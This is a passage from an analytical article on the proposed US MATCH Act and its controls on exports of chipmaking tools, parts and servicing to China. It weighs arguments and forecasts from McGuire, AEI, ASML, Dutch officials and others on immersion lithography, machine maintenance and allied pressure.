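| | Rules in December 2026 | MATCH Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | Dutch companies can still sell many models to most Chinese buyers | No sales to China |
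| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | US parts mostly blocked, Dutch and Japanese parts mostly allowed | Blocked from all allied suppliers |
| Servicing | US companies and citizens barred from advanced fabs, Dutch and Japanese engineers allowed | Barred for listed machines across China and for all equipment at covered facilities |

Servicing includes remote work, software updates, training and maintenance advice. The bill exempts existing fabs in China owned by companies headquartered elsewhere, so Samsung and SK Hynix could keep supplying their current plants.

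Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own rules to their machines, either directly or by restricting the use of essential American components. Officials could grant one extension of up to 90 days if allies were taking verifiable steps. The law would expire after five years.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains the threat behind the deadline. ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on American technology, and if they ignored the rule, the United States could fine them, seize assets or cut off their supply of American parts. Fines are a more credible threat than a cutoff, which is hard to believe because it would also stop ASML from building machines for TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

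The deadline also gives Chinese fabs time to stock up, as they did before the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023. At the rate it expects for 2026, ASML would ship about 53 immersion machines in 150 days. If Chinese fabs got a third of them, those 18 machines could process roughly 54,000 advanced wafers a month, based on the earlier estimate of 3,000 per machine.

Since April, a House amendment has removed the bill's blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

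The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, whose testimony on SMIC appears above, describes this version of the act as softer than the original, but says it would still ban US technology in exports of several important tools that China can buy now (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

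The new text names immersion machines and the advanced bonding machines that stack dies, according to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report. It keeps the exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs and gives the Commerce Department 150 days to issue rules. If allies don't match the US controls, those controls would extend to their equipment. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of other news reports, the text also presses allies to stop servicing machines at Chinese fabs.

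As of 9 December, the House was expecting to vote within days. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

### The case for covering the whole country

McGuire worked on technology controls at the White House and the State Department, so his November 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee was partly an assessment of his own work. He argued that a list of named companies can't keep up with China's fab construction and complicated corporate structures. He cited unlisted fabs linked to Huawei, some across the street from listed ones. He also named new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that officially make 28 nm chips but, he said, appear to be working on finer nodes.

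*Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, supports part of this argument. It describes substitute companies that could buy American equipment when restricted companies could not, possibly until December 2024. Under a countrywide control, officials would only need to know that a machine was going to China, which is much easier to establish than what a fab will make with it.

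The drawback of a countrywide control is that it also stops sales to fabs that have nothing to do with AI. McGuire would go further than the bill and restrict all tools that can process 300 mm wafers, including those for ordinary chips. He also wants to slow China's growth in that market, citing a projection that its share of older-node production will rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027. Such a broad control would strengthen China's complaint that the United States is suppressing Chinese industry in the name of security.

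Fedasiuk and Torres, researchers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, focus on AI chips. In July 2026 they wrote that Huawei was close to producing advanced ones "by the millions" with older lithography machines. Their April report, AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), sets out the calculation:

- ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and Chinese companies bought about 90 of them.
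- Each machine could make up to 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year.
- A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and immersion machines have to repeat the dozen or so most demanding ones two to four times.
- The 90 machines could therefore support several million 7 nm wafers.

The increase in purchases was large. McGuire gives 15–20 immersion machines a year for 2021 and 2022. The output figure is also plausible, since 90 machines making 3,000 wafers a month each would make about 3.2 million a year if they made nothing else.

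By the same calculation, Huawei needs only three to four immersion machines to meet its 2026 target, which AEI puts at 1.6 million logic dies. This assumes 13 working dies per wafer, the low estimate for large AI dies, which means about 10,000 wafers a month. A ban on new machines would therefore come too late to keep Huawei's output below a million dies a year, though it could limit much larger expansion later.

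Millions of dies are still a small share of the world's computing power. AEI estimates that China has only 1–2% of the production capacity of the United States and its partners.

### How long the machines would run without service

Only a ban on servicing could reduce what China's existing machines produce, and its effect depends on how long they would keep working without service. The Biden administration had already sought such a ban in 2024, when it urged the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment in China, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Dutch engineers were still in China two and a half years later.

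Supporters expect the machines to deteriorate without specialist maintenance, which AEI says immersion machines need about every six months, often from ASML itself. McGuire thinks a ban would probably degrade China's advanced production, and that without one China may keep its 7 nm capacity for the foreseeable future. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, expects it to hamper Chinese logic production "in a way no other policy tool can match".

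The six-month figure is how often the machines need maintenance. It doesn't show how quickly they would fail without ASML's support. Chinese engineers could do some of the work badly or slowly and still keep a machine running. They could also take parts from one machine to repair another.

The 2022 restrictions were a partial test. According to McGuire, they caused all US companies to stop maintaining machines at advanced Chinese fabs, both in person and remotely. SMIC South has expanded since then, so its American etching and deposition tools must have kept working or been replaced. That is evidence against a rapid collapse, but it may not apply to lithography, where the alignment is more delicate and Chinese substitutes are weaker. Dutch and Japanese engineers also stayed at SMIC, so the fab never lost all its foreign help.

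The size of the fleet also makes a quick collapse less likely. @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous lithography engineer, estimates in *Lithography War* that about 350 advanced machines are at risk. By the earlier estimate, 34 immersion machines are enough for 100,000 advanced wafers a month. If half of the remaining machines broke down each year, about 44 would still be working after three years. China could keep making AI chips with those, but it would have to make far fewer other chips.

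However, a machine can become useless for 7 nm chips long before it breaks down. Multiple patterning needs very precise alignment, so a small loss of accuracy could ruin AI chips without affecting 28 nm production. In that case, a service ban would hurt advanced fabs first.

Supporters of tighter controls predict that SMIC's yield and output at 7 nm would fall within a few maintenance cycles. Opponents predict that Chinese engineers would take over the maintenance and learn from it. SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm yield or output, so outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs such as a drop in shipments of Ascend chips, which a shortage of HBM could also cause.

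### Parts and the speed of Chinese substitution

ASML's main public objection is that a ban would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has sales to protect, but others without that interest agree. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that such laws defeat their purpose by strengthening China's commitment to building its own chip industry.

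McGuire answers that China is already trying as hard as it can, and that chipmaking equipment is harder to copy than solar panels or batteries. Chinese toolmakers' growth after 2022 fits both his view and the one he disputes. On McGuire's account, letting these toolmakers keep buying foreign parts is the larger mistake. Japan and the United States are the main suppliers of the subsystems inside the machines, and toolmakers often design a machine to accept parts from more than one supplier, so blocking only American parts shifts orders to Japan.

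Aishengna's immersion machines are the clearest example of reliance on foreign parts, since some critical ones reportedly come from Japan. A ban on parts could slow production now but would have less effect once Chinese suppliers catch up. If the ban took effect in 2027, a good test of its effect would be whether Aishengna still made the 20 machines it plans to make that year.

Parts are also harder to control than complete machines, because they are small and many are used in other industries. AEI accepts that China might buy parts through other countries and assemble machines at home. It considers this much harder than buying complete machines, and would control complete machines first.

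@lithos_graphein, who claims 30 years of experience in lithography, makes a more technical case against a service ban. If ASML's engineers left, Aishengna could take over the 350 machines, worth more than $25 billion, and learn from their operating data, which ASML uses to improve its designs. In this view, continued sales keep Chinese rivals out of the market. Nikon makes immersion machines of similar quality to ASML's but still can't get them into advanced fabs.

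The argument about data is plausible but needs more support. According to @lithos_graphein, even the fabs can't see some of these data. ASML's departure wouldn't automatically make the data readable. Chinese engineers can already take apart a machine their fab owns, so a service ban would mainly give them a stronger reason to do so and more machines to practise on.

The claim that continued sales would block a Chinese competitor "forever" is too strong. Aishengna began production while ASML was still selling to China, and government pressure to buy domestic equipment gives it customers that Nikon never had. @lithos_graphein also rejects forecasts that China will make the restricted immersion machines by 2030. If those forecasts are wrong, the United States has more time to negotiate with its allies.

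### Revenue, sovereignty and retaliation

The bill would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). This is a worst case, since it is most of what the company expects to earn in China this year. Servicing and upgrading installed machines also brought ASML €5.62 billion worldwide in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, said the American limits then in force affected only a few systems.

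Losing its sales to China would hurt ASML but would probably not force it to cut research while the AI boom lasts. By ASML's July forecast, sales outside China will come to €34–36 billion in 2026, which is within the range it expected in January for worldwide sales. Other customers might also buy some of the machines that China couldn't, since ASML is already looking for ways to make more of them. The argument that lost sales would force research cuts would be stronger in a slump, or for suppliers that depend more on China.

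The Dutch government's main argument is that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export to China. Foreign trade minister Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to block the bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Members of the Dutch parliament support the government's position, and some want European measures to protect ASML. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

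The bill partly addresses this objection by letting allies write their own rules and allowing the United States to lift its controls once they do. But the allies' rules must have the same practical effect as the American ones, so the Dutch could not adopt a different policy.

McGuire defends the pressure by pointing to years of negotiations that left important gaps. He compares it to the 2022 controls on Russia, when the United States exempted allies that adopted equivalent measures. The comparison is limited because European governments themselves wanted to restrict trade with Russia. Negotiation has also achieved a lot with the Dutch, including their refusal to license EUV exports and the later licence requirements for immersion machines. But it has worked slowly, and Chinese fabs bought equipment in the meantime.

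Allied cooperation matters even to people who want strict controls. In 2023, Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security argued that it was vital to a targeted policy on chips, a view she revisited in *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease, 2025). SMIC South's growth with Dutch and Japanese help supports her argument, but it doesn't show whether threats would secure more cooperation or less.

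AEI acknowledges that China is likely to retaliate. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has acted on such objections before, as when it banned gallium exports in 2024. In 2025, China and the United States agreed to ease controls on rare earth magnets and chip design software.

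A law would make that kind of deal harder. BIS can withdraw its own rule in exchange for a concession, but it can't repeal an act of Congress. Chinese threats would therefore be less likely to get the controls removed, and the United States would find it harder to end a damaging dispute. The Netherlands and Japan could also face retaliation over a policy they had opposed.

AEI argues that letting China continue to stockpile machines would do far more harm than any of these consequences. It doesn't estimate the harm in either case, so this is a judgement about priorities. Someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power can reasonably accept severe trade losses, but those losses would bring little benefit if the controls failed within a few years.

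### How earlier forecasts have fared

Neither side has a long record of precise forecasts, but several of their earlier judgements can now be compared with later evidence.

| Judgement | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fouquet, October 2025: ASML's sales to China would fall significantly in 2026 | China's share of sales fell sharply, but revenue changed much less |
| McGuire, November 2025: a fab using only Chinese machines could probably make nothing finer than 90 nm | Chinese immersion machines are in tests at 28 nm, but contain Japanese parts |
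| McGuire, November 2025: it was unclear whether China could reach 5 nm without EUV | SMIC's N+3 is denser than its 7 nm process but short of TSMC's 5 nm |
| AEI, April 2026: China could print Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies in 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips implies about 3 million dies |

McGuire's predictions about chip nodes have held up, although only a year has passed. His judgement on Chinese machines looks less secure. If Aishengna's tools pass their tests, a fab using mostly Chinese equipment will be able to make chips at nodes much finer than 90 nm, even if a fab using only Chinese equipment still can't match it. AEI's forecast of the number of dies was, if anything, too low. That supports its claim that older machines are enough for large-scale production, but doesn't show that a ban would reduce production.

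Fouquet's forecast is the most widely quoted, and it appears in two forms. Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger* reports that in December 2024 he described China's chip industry as 10 to 15 years behind. McGuire cites him as saying that China would need 10 to 15 years to match ASML's most advanced machines. The first version is too pessimistic about China if it refers to chips, since SMIC is about five years behind TSMC in density. The second implies that China would match those machines between 2034 and 2039, which is close to AI Futures Project's forecast for commercial Chinese EUV.

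If the second version is right, a ban on parts and service could have years to take effect before Chinese machines made it irrelevant. That version also weakens ASML's warning about rapid substitution, unless the ban itself would lead China to build those machines sooner. The MATCH Act's five-year term would end in about 2031, well before the earliest of those dates.
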